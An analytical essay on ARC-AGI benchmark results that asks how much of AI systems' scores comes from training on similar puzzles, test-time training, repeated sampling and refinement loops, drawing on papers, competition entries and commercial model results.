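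Models also start with some disadvantages. A person sees a grid, while Cole and Osman's model received it as rows of numbers. Its training data included translations of grids between images, text and English descriptions, which partly made up for its inability to see them. People also wrote the puzzles, so human solvers already share the designers' sense of what a natural rule looks like, which a model may have to learn from examples.

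These are good reasons to allow a model some training on puzzles, but not an unlimited amount. A person working eight hours every day would need nearly three years to get through a million puzzles at half a minute each, the typical human time for ARC-AGI-1. It would take more than 28 years at five minutes each, the later estimate for ARC-AGI-2. The people who set the human baselines had not practiced nearly that much. ARC Prize, for instance, did not select its roughly 500 ARC-AGI-3 testers for puzzle experience.

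People learn what a hole is from everyday life, but they don't practice on thousands of puzzles in which the number of holes determines a color. A model that has had this practice needs to infer less than a person does to reach the same answer. A model may need a million puzzles to learn what a child learns from handling blocks. The practice would then be a fair substitute for childhood, but the model would still be a much less efficient learner, and Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

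### Practice as a source of priors

Cole and Osman acknowledge that their best results required heavy training on puzzles. They think this training taught their model Core Knowledge and subtler habits, such as preferring the kinds of simple rules people like and checking a guess against the other examples. It also taught the model that each example consists of an input and an output. A model that lacked all this would waste much of its effort during the test working out what kind of problem it faced.

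They also tried to discourage memorization. When a generated puzzle left part of its rule unclear, the model tended to store a default answer in its weights instead of using clues in the examples, so they put more information in the puzzles than a solver needed.

Cole and Osman also argue that learning should continue during the test. Deep learning uses an optimizer to adjust a network's weights, but developers normally stop running the optimizer once training ends. Cole and Osman keep it running with test-time training, which adjusts the weights on variations of a puzzle's own demonstration pairs.

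Suppose the correct answer is the color of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A model might first guess the color of the thinnest line, because that happens to fit the early examples. It may then look for thickness in the grids and ignore where the lines cross. Test-time training can correct the mistake and let the model read the grids again with a better idea of what matters. On this view, test-time training is a way of learning a new skill from a few examples, which is what ARC-AGI was built to test. ARC Prize lists it as one possible way to recombine knowledge during a test.

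Cole and Osman tested three sizes of model on the 100 fully private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The middle column shows the results with voting added, in which the model solves rotated and flipped copies of a puzzle and submits its most common answers.

| Model size | Share of training data used | Direct answer | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
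| Base | All | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | About 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The base model had seen about ten times as much training data as the large one, yet it did worse until test-time training began. If the extra data had mainly stored solutions the model could use directly, the benefit should have appeared before test-time training. Cole and Osman suggest that long training moves basic knowledge into the network's early layers and leaves the later layers freer to learn something new. They don't test this explanation, and the comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size as well as training. They report that a later version with more puzzle training reached 58%.

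Some of Cole and Osman's training data fits poorly with the claim that practice supplied only priors. It included puzzles generated from grid operations modeled on those of the 2020 competition winner, and new examples of all 400 public training puzzles. They say the new examples helped through "increased exposure to task-specific patterns and transformations", which sounds like practice on particular kinds of rule. But they found that training on computer code helped more than training on ordinary language tasks. They give no figure for this gain, but since code has no colored grids, it probably reflects a more general skill, such as keeping track of context.

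Ouellette argues that test-time training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. A language model with broad training, plus the flipped and rotated copies, solved 90% of the seven new tasks with test-time training and 50% without it. Without the broad training, it solved only 36%, even with the copies and test-time training. Ouellette concludes that most of the success came from the broad training, which may have included similar operations, such as reversing the rows of a matrix.

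That conclusion is plausible, but test-time training may have produced the rise from 50% to 90% either by retrieving a rule the model already knew or by helping it build a new rule from familiar parts. Ouellette couldn't inspect the model's original training data to find out which. The experiment also used a very small model and rules much simpler than those in most ARC-AGI puzzles.

CompressARC shows that a system can learn to solve some puzzles during the test without any earlier practice. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, a tiny network starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solves at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its creators built some knowledge into the network's structure, such as how to treat symmetrical grids. Cole and Osman are therefore right that adjusting weights during a test can capture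 an unfamiliar rule, but this method alone scores far below systems that trained on similar puzzles beforehand.

### Where the two sides disagree

Few people on either side deny that trained systems do some inference, or that training on similar puzzles helps them. They disagree about the following questions, most of which evidence could settle:

- How much of a score comes from training on similar puzzles? If a model without such training scored nearly as well, the objection about practice would lose most of its force.
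- How much comes from extra attempts and computing? The o3 preview rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. The additional work might be a deeper search for the rule, or just more guesses and a good way of choosing among them.
- What counts as the system under test? Cole and Osman include the optimizer that runs during the test. Others would test the model alone, or include the software that manages its memory. This is partly a matter of definition, but it can change a score by tens of percentage points.
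- Do right answers rest on the intended rules? A solver can produce the correct grid by following an accidental pattern that happens to give the same result.
- Do high scores carry over to other abilities? If practice has made a model better at finding rules in general, it should also improve on unfamiliar problems that look nothing like colored grids.

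## How much of the score comes from training on similar puzzles

AI companies don't publish their training data, so nobody outside them can compare a leading model with a version that wasn't trained on ARC-style puzzles. Researchers have instead looked for signs of ARC-AGI training in the models' behavior, and have trained small systems on known sets of puzzles. The small systems give much clearer measurements, but training on similar puzzles may affect large models differently.

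### Signs of exposure in commercial models

The best-known sign of training on similar puzzles is that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta, although its prompt gave no color code. Even guessing two different colors from the benchmark's ten would match both numbers only once in 90 tries, so coincidence is unlikely. Gemini evidently recognized the benchmark from the layout of the grids alone.

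The color names don't show how much the exposure raised Gemini's score. A model could learn the color code from articles and software about the benchmark without practicing on any puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also does little to help a model find a puzzle's rule. Gemini could have used the same names after reading a hundred puzzles or training on ten million. The observation comes from a single line of the model's working, and ARC Prize (2025) reasonably calls it "one bit of evidence".

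Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, measured a change in scores. They had noticed that models' explanations of their answers sometimes relied on the digits that stand for colors, which are supposed to be arbitrary. They therefore replaced the digits with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and an at sign for 3, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles in both forms. The rules and the prompt stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was the only model they tested this way, at medium reasoning effort, with two runs in each condition:

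| Puzzles | Run | Score with digits | Score with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.47% | 13.47% |

The average score fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 figure is rough, because 8 points is nine or ten puzzles out of 120, and the two runs with symbols differ by more than 3 points.

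Beger and colleagues think GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits by training on ARC puzzles. But the symbols may just be harder for language models to process. Their training data contains many tables of digits, from spreadsheets, code and mathematics, but few tables of punctuation marks, so they would probably handle digits better even if ARC-AGI had never existed. The software that splits text into tokens, the chunks a model processes, may also split rows of punctuation in awkward places.

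The experiment had no control for this. One control would be to shuffle the digits, so that the usual black background appears as 7 instead of 0. The grids would be just as easy to read but would no longer match ARC-AGI's usual color code, so a fall in the score would be better evidence of practice with ARC-AGI in particular. Another would be to ask the model to copy or count cells in both kinds of grid, which would test reading without requiring it to find a rule.

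The 14-point fall would be hard to interpret even with these controls. The answers to the public puzzles are on the internet, so GPT-5.2 may have memorized some of them and been unable to match them to puzzles written in symbols. Part of the fall would then come from memorized answers rather than practice on similar puzzles. Practice also contributes to the remaining 65%, because a model that has learned to check whether colors depend on the number of holes can do the same with punctuation marks. The fall therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much practice contributes. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

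### Public and hidden scores

If a model has memorized answers, it should do worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones. According to The Decoder, the startup Poetiq found this drop in many language models and expected its own ARC-AGI-1 score to dip for the same reason. But Beger and colleagues describe the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles as somewhat easier than the private ones, which would produce a gap even without memorization. ARC-AGI-2 allows a fairer comparison because its designers matched the evaluation sets so that people score about equally on each.

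The gaps between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 are fairly small. Land (2026) reports 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones for a solver that weighs competing hypotheses about each puzzle. The solver spent about twice as much per puzzle on the semi-private set, so the gap might have been wider with equal budgets. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports 49.86% on the public set with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, while the ARC Prize Foundation measured 42.4% on the semi-private set. The two tests used different settings, which may account for some of that difference.

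Scores can differ between two sets of puzzles even when no leak is possible. The 2025 competition winner, NVARC, ran offline and had seen neither set. It scored 27.64% on the competition's leaderboard, according to NVIDIA, but 24.03% on the fully private puzzles that decided the prizes. Chance is one likely cause, and when a team submits many versions, its best leaderboard score also tends to be a lucky one. When Nguyen and Trinh ran identical versions of a system based on NVARC several times, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so Land's gap of about 3 points is too small to be good evidence of memorization.

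Even a negligible gap would be evidence only that systems hadn't memorized the answers; they could still have trained on similar puzzles. Changing the kind of puzzle is a better test of whether such training raised their scores. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and found that every type of system scored only one-third to one-half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde argues from the same pattern that the models had learned to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rather than to reason abstractly. But some of the drop must come from the new puzzles being harder.

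The gap has since nearly closed for the best models, and is under three points for GPT-6.2. This could mean that the models got better at reasoning, or that their developers trained them on puzzles like the new ones. mvakde favors the second explanation, pointing out that models without extended reasoning remained in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. That shows the gains came from the later stages of training, but not that ARC-style puzzles caused them. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't tell whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because of contamination.

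### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA built NVARC and deliberately and openly trained it on similar puzzles. The system had to solve 240 puzzles in twelve hours on four modest graphics chips, which ruled out a large model that reasons at length. According to NVIDIA, they moved the complex reasoning into the preparation of training data. Larger open models broke puzzles down into concepts and generated new puzzles in stages, writing both descriptions and program code for them. Running the code served as a check.

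The NVARC team's code page lists about 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which the team expanded to 3.2 million by adding altered copies. The team trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, on these and a smaller share of puzzles from other public collections. It also used test-time training. According to NVIDIA, the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". Critics say much the same about systems that have practiced on similar puzzles in general.

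It is hard to tell how much of the 24% came from the synthetic puzzles. NVARC's main solver was an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 program, which had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. But the ARChitects raised their score to 16.53% in 2025, and Chollet and colleagues attribute that rise to changes in the model's design. Better engineering could therefore explain much of NVARC's improvement too.

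Nguyen and Trinh tested whether further training would help, starting with NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles over four runs. Further training on about 1,150 real ARC puzzles raised the average to 31.72% over 22 runs. They also generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, accepting a rule only if it behaved differently from the others on a fixed set of grids. A model trained on all of these and the real puzzles scored 28.61%, no better than the released model. Five other models trained partly on synthetic puzzles scored between 26.5% and 29.3%.

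One of those models had trained on 36,000 synthetic puzzles produced by just 72 programs. On new puzzles from the same programs, it solved 148 out of 240, up from 14 before the training. Learning the programs' rules did not help it on real evaluation puzzles, where it went from 9 correct answers to 8, out of 47.

The practice puzzles probably have to resemble the real ones closely. In the set of 95,993, the output grid was the same size as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Every input also contained exactly six colors and a color key in the border. A skeptic who thinks developers can raise a score by training on millions of puzzles therefore has to assume that the puzzles are good imitations. The result also counts against Cole and Osman's view that practice teaches a general skill of finding rules, because if it did, practice on 12,000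 different rules should have helped at least a little.

This result calls for caution because Nguyen and Trinh ran most of the synthetic mixtures only once, and the model had already trained on NVARC's 3.2 million examples. More practice may have added little because the model had already gained most of the benefit from those examples.

Further training also did little for Qwen3.8-27B, a larger reasoning model. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and raised its score within the twelve-hour limit from 26.81% to 44.03%, but they attribute most of the gain to better use of the time. The original model had already scored about 44% without a time limit. However, nobody outside the model's developer knows how many ARC-style puzzles it trained on during its original training.

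Developers of reasoning models can easily get puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI. The dataset *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* contains ARC-style puzzles with instructions to solve them by writing Python code. The format suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The dataset's existence doesn't show that any leading model trained on it.

### Systems trained from scratch

A system that starts with random weights has trained only on data its designers gave it, so they can measure the effect of training on similar puzzles much more directly. CompressARC, which learns each puzzle separately, is the extreme case. It looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, a small set of weights from which it can reproduce the demonstration pairs with few corrections. It then uses the same weights to fill in the missing output. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary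 gaming graphics card.

The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, learns from many puzzles together. It keeps a draft of the answer and a set of numbers that work like scratch paper. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates these numbers several times, using the input grid and the current draft, and then revises the draft. This way, a small network can correct its early mistakes. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with seven million parameters.

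TRM's parameter count leaves out most of what the model stores. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of this type also learn a separate code for every rotated, flipped or recolored copy of every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-1, these codes add about 448 million parameters. The developer mvakde makes the same criticism and says the codes make TRM more like a lookup table.

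TRM also needs a lot of training, although it uses few puzzles. Ronan McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that full training takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, or 576 million presentations. The competition's hardware allowed about 1% of that, so McGovern trained a model on public puzzles beforehand and then adapted it. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simplified version that reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 after 100,000 passes through its training data.

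The transformer built by mvakde did about as well as TRM without repeatedly revising its answers. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 67 cents of computing in total. When it trained on each puzzle separately, its ARC-AGI-1 score dropped to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so more than half of its original score on that benchmark came from training on other puzzles.

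Zhao and colleagues came closest to answering the main question experimentally. They trained the same network with and without synthetic examples, repeating each condition three or four times. For ARC-AGI-1, they used existing programs that generate 1,000 synthetic examples for each of the 400 training puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, they had an AI coding agent write similar programs for all 1,000 training puzzles, then checked the results. The synthetic examples followed the rules of puzzles already in the training data, so they added no new kinds of puzzle.

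| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| mvakde's transformer | One puzzle at a time | 20% | Not given |
| mvakde's transformer | Public puzzles together | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | Public puzzles together | 45% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, standard codes | Public puzzles together | 60.0% | 15.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, standard codes | The same, with synthetic examples | 78.5% | 28.2% |
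| Zhao and colleagues, compact codes | Public puzzles together | 64.9% | 18.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, compact codes | The same, with synthetic examples | 80.7% | 37.2% |

The synthetic examples added 16 to 19 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 13 to 19 points on ARC-AGI-2, where they doubled the score of the better design. Changing how the network stored its codes added only 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 by itself. With longer training, the best version reached 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Extra examples of the older ARC-AGI-1 rules also raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 18.6% to 28.5% in a single run.

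As skeptics can point out, practice doubled a score without any new idea about how to reason. But the extra practice covered only the training puzzles' rules, and the network still did better on evaluation puzzles, so defenders can rightly answer that it must have learned something more general than a list of rules. The gain is real generalization, but a person wouldn't need a thousand more examples of each training puzzle to achieve it, and that counts against the system under Chollet's definition.

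These systems are all neural networks. The 2020 competition winner matched CompressARC's 20% without a neural network, but its author had prepared it for the puzzles by writing grid operations by hand.

Practice before the test and learning during it can also depend on each other. The model collection *arc tiny transformer models* includes a 50-million-parameter network saved at several stages of training. Its direct answers solved 0.75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after 100 million tokens of training and 9.0% after three billion. Test-time training and voting over 128 candidate answers then raised the three-billion-token version's score to 47.75%. The 9.0% may understate how much practice contributed, because the later steps might have achieved much less with an untrained network.

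### Training on evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs

TRM and its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), trained on the demonstration pairs of the same public puzzles that researchers used to score them. This was necessary because both models rely on a learned code for each puzzle. During training, the network receives an input grid together with the puzzle's code, and the code gradually comes to represent the rule. At the test, the network receives a new grid and the same code. A puzzle absent from training has no code, so the network cannot determine which rule to apply.

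The training data did not include the answers to the test inputs, though this method may sound like training on the test. HRM drew wide attention in 2025 for scoring 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with a main network of 27 million parameters, and ARC Prize examined it in *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*. According to Zhao and colleagues, ARC Prize concluded that training on the demonstration pairs "does not imply any data leakage". ARC Prize also attributed HRM's performance partly to less visible features, such as the way it repeatedly revises its answers and the altered copies of puzzles in its training data, and drew attention to the codes.

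ARC Prize's conclusion about leakage is reasonable. Every solver is allowed to learn from the demonstration pairs, and test-time training also adjusts a network's weights on them. But HRM and TRM learn all the evaluation puzzles together over a long training run, so they can use what they learn from one to solve another. A person taking the test could do this to some extent, but would not study the whole test for hours before answering the first question.

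In a stricter procedure, Zhao and colleagues trained a network on ARC-AGI-1, froze its shared weights, and let it learn only a small new code from each unfamiliar puzzle's demonstration pairs. The best version solved 12.2% of 114 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, compared with 37.2% for the network trained in the usual way with synthetic examples. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the frozen network had trained only on ARC-AGI-1, but the low score suggests that systems of this type depend heavily on training with the puzzles they will face.

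### How to measure the effect in large models

For small networks trained from scratch, training on other puzzles accounts for more than half of the score on ARC-AGI-1. No such estimate exists for the leading commercial models, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot provide one. The color names are consistent with an effect of almost any size, and GPT-5.2's score could have fallen for many reasons, so neither shows how much of the score comes from training on similar puzzles.

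A controlled experiment could settle the question. A developer would remove ARC-style material from a model's general training data, then train copies of the model on different numbers of ARC-style puzzles. One copy might get none, another the few hundred needed to learn the format, and others 100,000 or several million. Copies given fewer puzzles would get other reasoning problems instead, so that all had the same amount of training. The developer could check the filtering with ARC Prize's accidental test, since a copy that had never seen the benchmark shouldn't know that 3 stands for green in ARC puzzles.

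All the copies would then attempt the same hidden puzzles with the same computing budget. Each would repeat the test several times, because scores can vary by a couple of points between identical runs. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) uses a similar design for two small networks. It varies the amount of training before and during the test separately, and returns the network to its original state after each puzzle so that nothing carries over.

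If practice mainly teaches the format and Core Knowledge, scores should rise quickly over the first few hundred puzzles and then level off. If the gains come from dense coverage, scores should keep rising even after millions of practice puzzles, and they should rise most on hidden puzzles that closely resemble the practice ones. Adding some puzzles outside the generator's range would help distinguish the two explanations.

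Only a company that trains large models from scratch can run the full experiment. Outside researchers could run a cheaper version by training copies of an open model on different amounts of puzzle data. They usually couldn't undo the effect of puzzles the model had already seen, so they would measure only the effect of the added training.

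## How much of the score comes from repeated attempts and extra computing

A system's score depends on its training and on how much computing it uses while solving the puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% with software that made it check and revise its work. To a skeptic, this looks like guessing until one guess is right. A defender would reply that people also solve puzzles by trying ideas and dropping the ones that fail.

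### What counts as an attempt

People use the word "attempt" for three different things:

- A submitted answer is a grid that the system hands in for marking. The rules allow two for each test input.
- A candidate is a grid or program that the system produces privately and may throw away. Only time and money limit the number of candidates.
- A reasoning model can also try several ideas while working toward a single answer. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000. Both solved it.

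People and AI systems can submit the same number of answers, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026). People can also consider and reject as many ideas as they like before they answer, so generating candidate answers without submitting them is not in itself an unfair advantage. However, systems can consider thousands of complete solutions to one puzzle, which no person does.

A simple formula shows how much repetition can help. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

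1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of producing at least one right answer is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, in two attempts and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, in ten.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that failing once doesn't make failing again more likely. This is rarely true of puzzles, because a model that misunderstands a rule will often misunderstand it the same way next time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle in half of the set and no chance on the other half. It still averages 30% on a single attempt, but two attempts raise its average to only 42%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

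### Choosing among candidates

The formula gives the chance that at least one candidate is right, but the system still has to pick it out. If it produces ten candidates and submits two at random, its chance of success is 51%, the same as if it had produced only two. Any gain above 51%, up to the maximum of 97%, depends on choosing better than at random.

Writing programs makes this choice much easier. The system writes a short program meant to carry out the puzzle's rule, rather than drawing the output grid directly. It runs the program on the input grid of each demonstration pair and compares the result with the known output, cell by cell. In the puzzle about holes, a program that turns every large shape blue fails if any known output contains a large shape of another color. The system can reject thousands of programs this way without seeing the answer to the test input.

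A program can reproduce every demonstration output and still fail on the test grid. In the extreme case, it could store the demonstration outputs and print the matching one. More often, it relies on a coincidence, such as the shapes with two holes also being the leftmost ones in all three demonstration pairs.

Checking can't fully make up for poor proposals, because the more wrong programs a system writes, the more of them pass by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that one wrong program in 200 passes. If a good system writes 1,000 programs and 100 are right, four or five wrong ones also pass, so about 96% of the programs that pass are right. If a poor system has to write a million programs to get 100 right ones, about 5,000 wrong ones also pass, and only about 2% of the programs that pass are right.

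Developers can choose among the surviving programs by preferring shorter ones, since a program that stores the outputs is usually long. They can also pick the test grid produced by the largest number of them.

When a model outputs the grid directly, there is no program to check, so developers often have the model solve several altered copies of the puzzle and choose the most common answer. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while right answers are the same. But if the model makes the same mistake on most of the copies, voting will select that mistake.

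### From brute force to test-time training

The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, was a brute-force program that solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. It relied almost entirely on generating candidate solutions and checking them.

Brute force of this kind gets much harder as rules get longer. With 200 operations to choose from, there are 320 billion sequences of five. A computer that tests a million sequences a second would need almost four days to try them all. Sequences of eight would take it about 80,000 years. Faster computers help only a little, because each extra step multiplies the work by 200.

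Chollet and colleagues list a $100,000 contest in 2022 and ARC Prize 2024, which offered $1.1 million. By 2024, all the top teams were adapting their systems to each puzzle during the test, mainly through test-time training. Cole and Osman had already used this method to help win a 2023 contest.

In test-time training, a model must learn from a puzzle's two to five demonstration pairs. A common method is to hide one pair's output and train the model to predict it from the other pairs, repeating this for each pair. A puzzle with three pairs gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, and recoloring each version in ten ways brings the total to 240. The model updates its weights on these exercises, answers the test input, and usually returns to its original weights before the next puzzle.

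Each adjustment during test-time training is a kind of attempt, because the model makes a prediction, compares it with a known output and updates its weights to reduce the error. Chollet and colleagues therefore count test-time training as a refinement loop that refines the model's weights. It can also fail in the same way as a program search, because the model can learn a coincidence that fits all the pairs.

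The ARChitects won the 2024 prize with 53.5% in the final scoring. MindsAI's program had scored 55.5%, but winners had to publish their code and MindsAI did not. ARC Prize noted at the time that models that produce the answer grid directly tend to solve different puzzles from systems that write programs. Combining the two approaches helps because they are less likely to fail on the same puzzles than two similar systems are.

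The developer Jeremy Berman reached almost the same score without adjusting any weights. His method had Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 write Python programs for each puzzle, tested them on the demonstration pairs, and asked the model to improve the best ones over several generations. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports a score of 53.6%, compared with 18% for the best language models by themselves. The contest allowed $10,000 in API charges for 500 puzzles, or $20 each, which paid for many candidate programs. The model could write many of the right programs, but it needed many tries and an outside check to find them.

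### OpenAI's o3

Two weeks later, in December 2024, the preview version of o3 beat Berman's score by a wide margin. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where it scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each sample is a complete run of the model, with its own reasoning and answer. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman estimates the cost per puzzle at $200 with six samples and $20,000 with 1,024. These figures are rough, since the larger setting used 172 times as much computing and should have cost about $34,000 per puzzle.

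Most of o3's score did not depend on taking many samples. Going from six samples to 1,024 added about 12 points, or less than two points for each doubling. The formula above shows that the samples were far from independent. If every puzzle had the same chance of success on every sample, and o3 always recognized a right answer, then a score of 75.7% with six samples would imply a 21% chance per sample, and the score with 1,024 would have been almost 100%. But o3 still failed on about half of the puzzles it had missed with six. Either it never produced the right answer to those puzzles, or it did and submitted a different one. OpenAI has not published how o3 chose among its samples, so outsiders can't tell which.

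The preview's training data also included 300 of the public training puzzles, far fewer than the millions in the dense-coverage argument. The 75.7% score therefore reflects both some practice on ARC-AGI and a large amount of computing.

OpenAI's released version of o3 cost a tiny fraction as much to run as the preview but scored lower, with 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at high reasoning effort and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. People who read about the preview's 87.5% in December and then used the released model were using a considerably weaker system. The 3% score also shows that extended reasoning did not generally solve puzzles of this kind, although nobody ran the preview's most expensive setting on ARC-AGI-2.

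### Refinement loops

Sampling 1,024 answers separately is wasteful because each attempt is made without information from the others' mistakes. A refinement loop proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the errors to write a better one. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" and introduced a separate leaderboard category for software that uses these loops.

The best-known example is software from the startup Poetiq. According to The Decoder, it guides a commercial model to write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and repairs any errors. It then combines the results of several independent runs. Chollet and colleagues verified that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 for about $60 per puzzle. By itself,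 that model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

Poetiq's loop added 23 points, nearly half of the 54% score, at 38 times the cost. That is more than the 12 points o3 gained with 172 times the computing. The comparison is loose, because the models and puzzles differ and o3 had less room to improve, but it fits the idea that attempts that learn from earlier ones help more than separate attempts. Poetiq's software also made other changes, including having the model write programs, so the 23 points reflect the whole procedure and not repetition alone.

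Berman's second system used a similar loop but replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%. English can express rules that are awkward to program, such as "extend the line until it hits something". But because a computer can't run English directly, a model has to follow the instructions, and a good rule can fail the check if the model follows it badly.

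One objection to Poetiq's result was that its software was built for ARC-AGI and might not transfer to practical work. Poetiq answered that the puzzle solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was meant for general use. Chollet and colleagues likewise described the refinement loops they had seen as specific to one domain. They added that a loop works only if the underlying model already knows enough about that domain. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, so a loop around it would probably have had nothing worth refining.

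Models soon passed Poetiq's score without outside software. Imbue (2026), an AI company that evolves programs to solve the puzzles, notes that the top ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) at the start of the year to 84.6% (an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think) by late February. ARC Prize had predicted in December 2025 that companies would build refinement into their own systems, where users can't see it. To the extent that this has happened, nobody outside the companies can count a leading model's attempts, since a single request may start one line of reasoning or dozens.

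### The 2026 competition

Scores from the yearly competition are easier to interpret because the amount of computing is fixed. Entrants' programs run offline on four L4 graphics chips and have up to twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles. That is an average of three minutes per puzzle, about as long as the designers' human testers took.

On the fully private puzzles, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% in 2026. The time limit and the number of chips were the same in both years, so a larger computing budget during the test can't explain the 67-point rise. This is the best evidence that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't simply reflect how much money someone spent on each puzzle.

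Better engineering let entrants do more within the limits, as Frieder's entry shows. It scored 87.22 on the semi-private puzzles using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compared with four billion for the model used by NVARC, the 2025 winner. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the larger model would need 352 gigabytes of memory, but the four chips have only 96 in total. Frieder removed some of the model's specialized parts, stored most of the rest at about three bits per parameter, and then trained the smaller version to limit the loss in performance. A second, faster model predicted the next few words so that the main model only had to check them.

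The entry uses a refinement loop. Several agents, which are copies of the model that can write files and run code, work separately on a puzzle, writing and testing programs. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, not to any single component.

At least one of Frieder's final entries also involved practice, since it used weights trained with reinforcement learning. The software recorded the agents' work on ARC-AGI puzzles so that the model could learn from it. The training therefore presumably involved similar puzzles, though Frieder doesn't say how many or how much they raised the score.

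Even less is known about what produced Chen's score. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not explain Chen's method or training data. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms only the score and the offline, hidden test. The 91.25% therefore should not be credited to either search or practice. All the winning solutions are open source, so researchers can test this by running Chen's program with fewer candidates, or without its checking step, and measuring how far the score falls.

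Faisal reports that a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is well above NVARC's best leaderboard score but far below the entries that passed 85%. Much of the gap with those entries may come from their general language training, or from the many extra hours of engineering that larger teams can put in.

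### Does search replace insight?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining far more positions than a person could, and a skeptic can say that programs that solve ARC puzzles do the same. A person who understands the puzzle about holes sees that the rectangles are a key, but a program could reach the same answer by trying every rule until one fits, without understanding anything.

The best recent example of this approach is AlexNot, which has no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It evolves programs for each puzzle and favors those that give the shortest description of the data. Hand-written pattern detectors for Core Knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition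 leaderboard, which suggests that it solved some puzzles NVARC could not.

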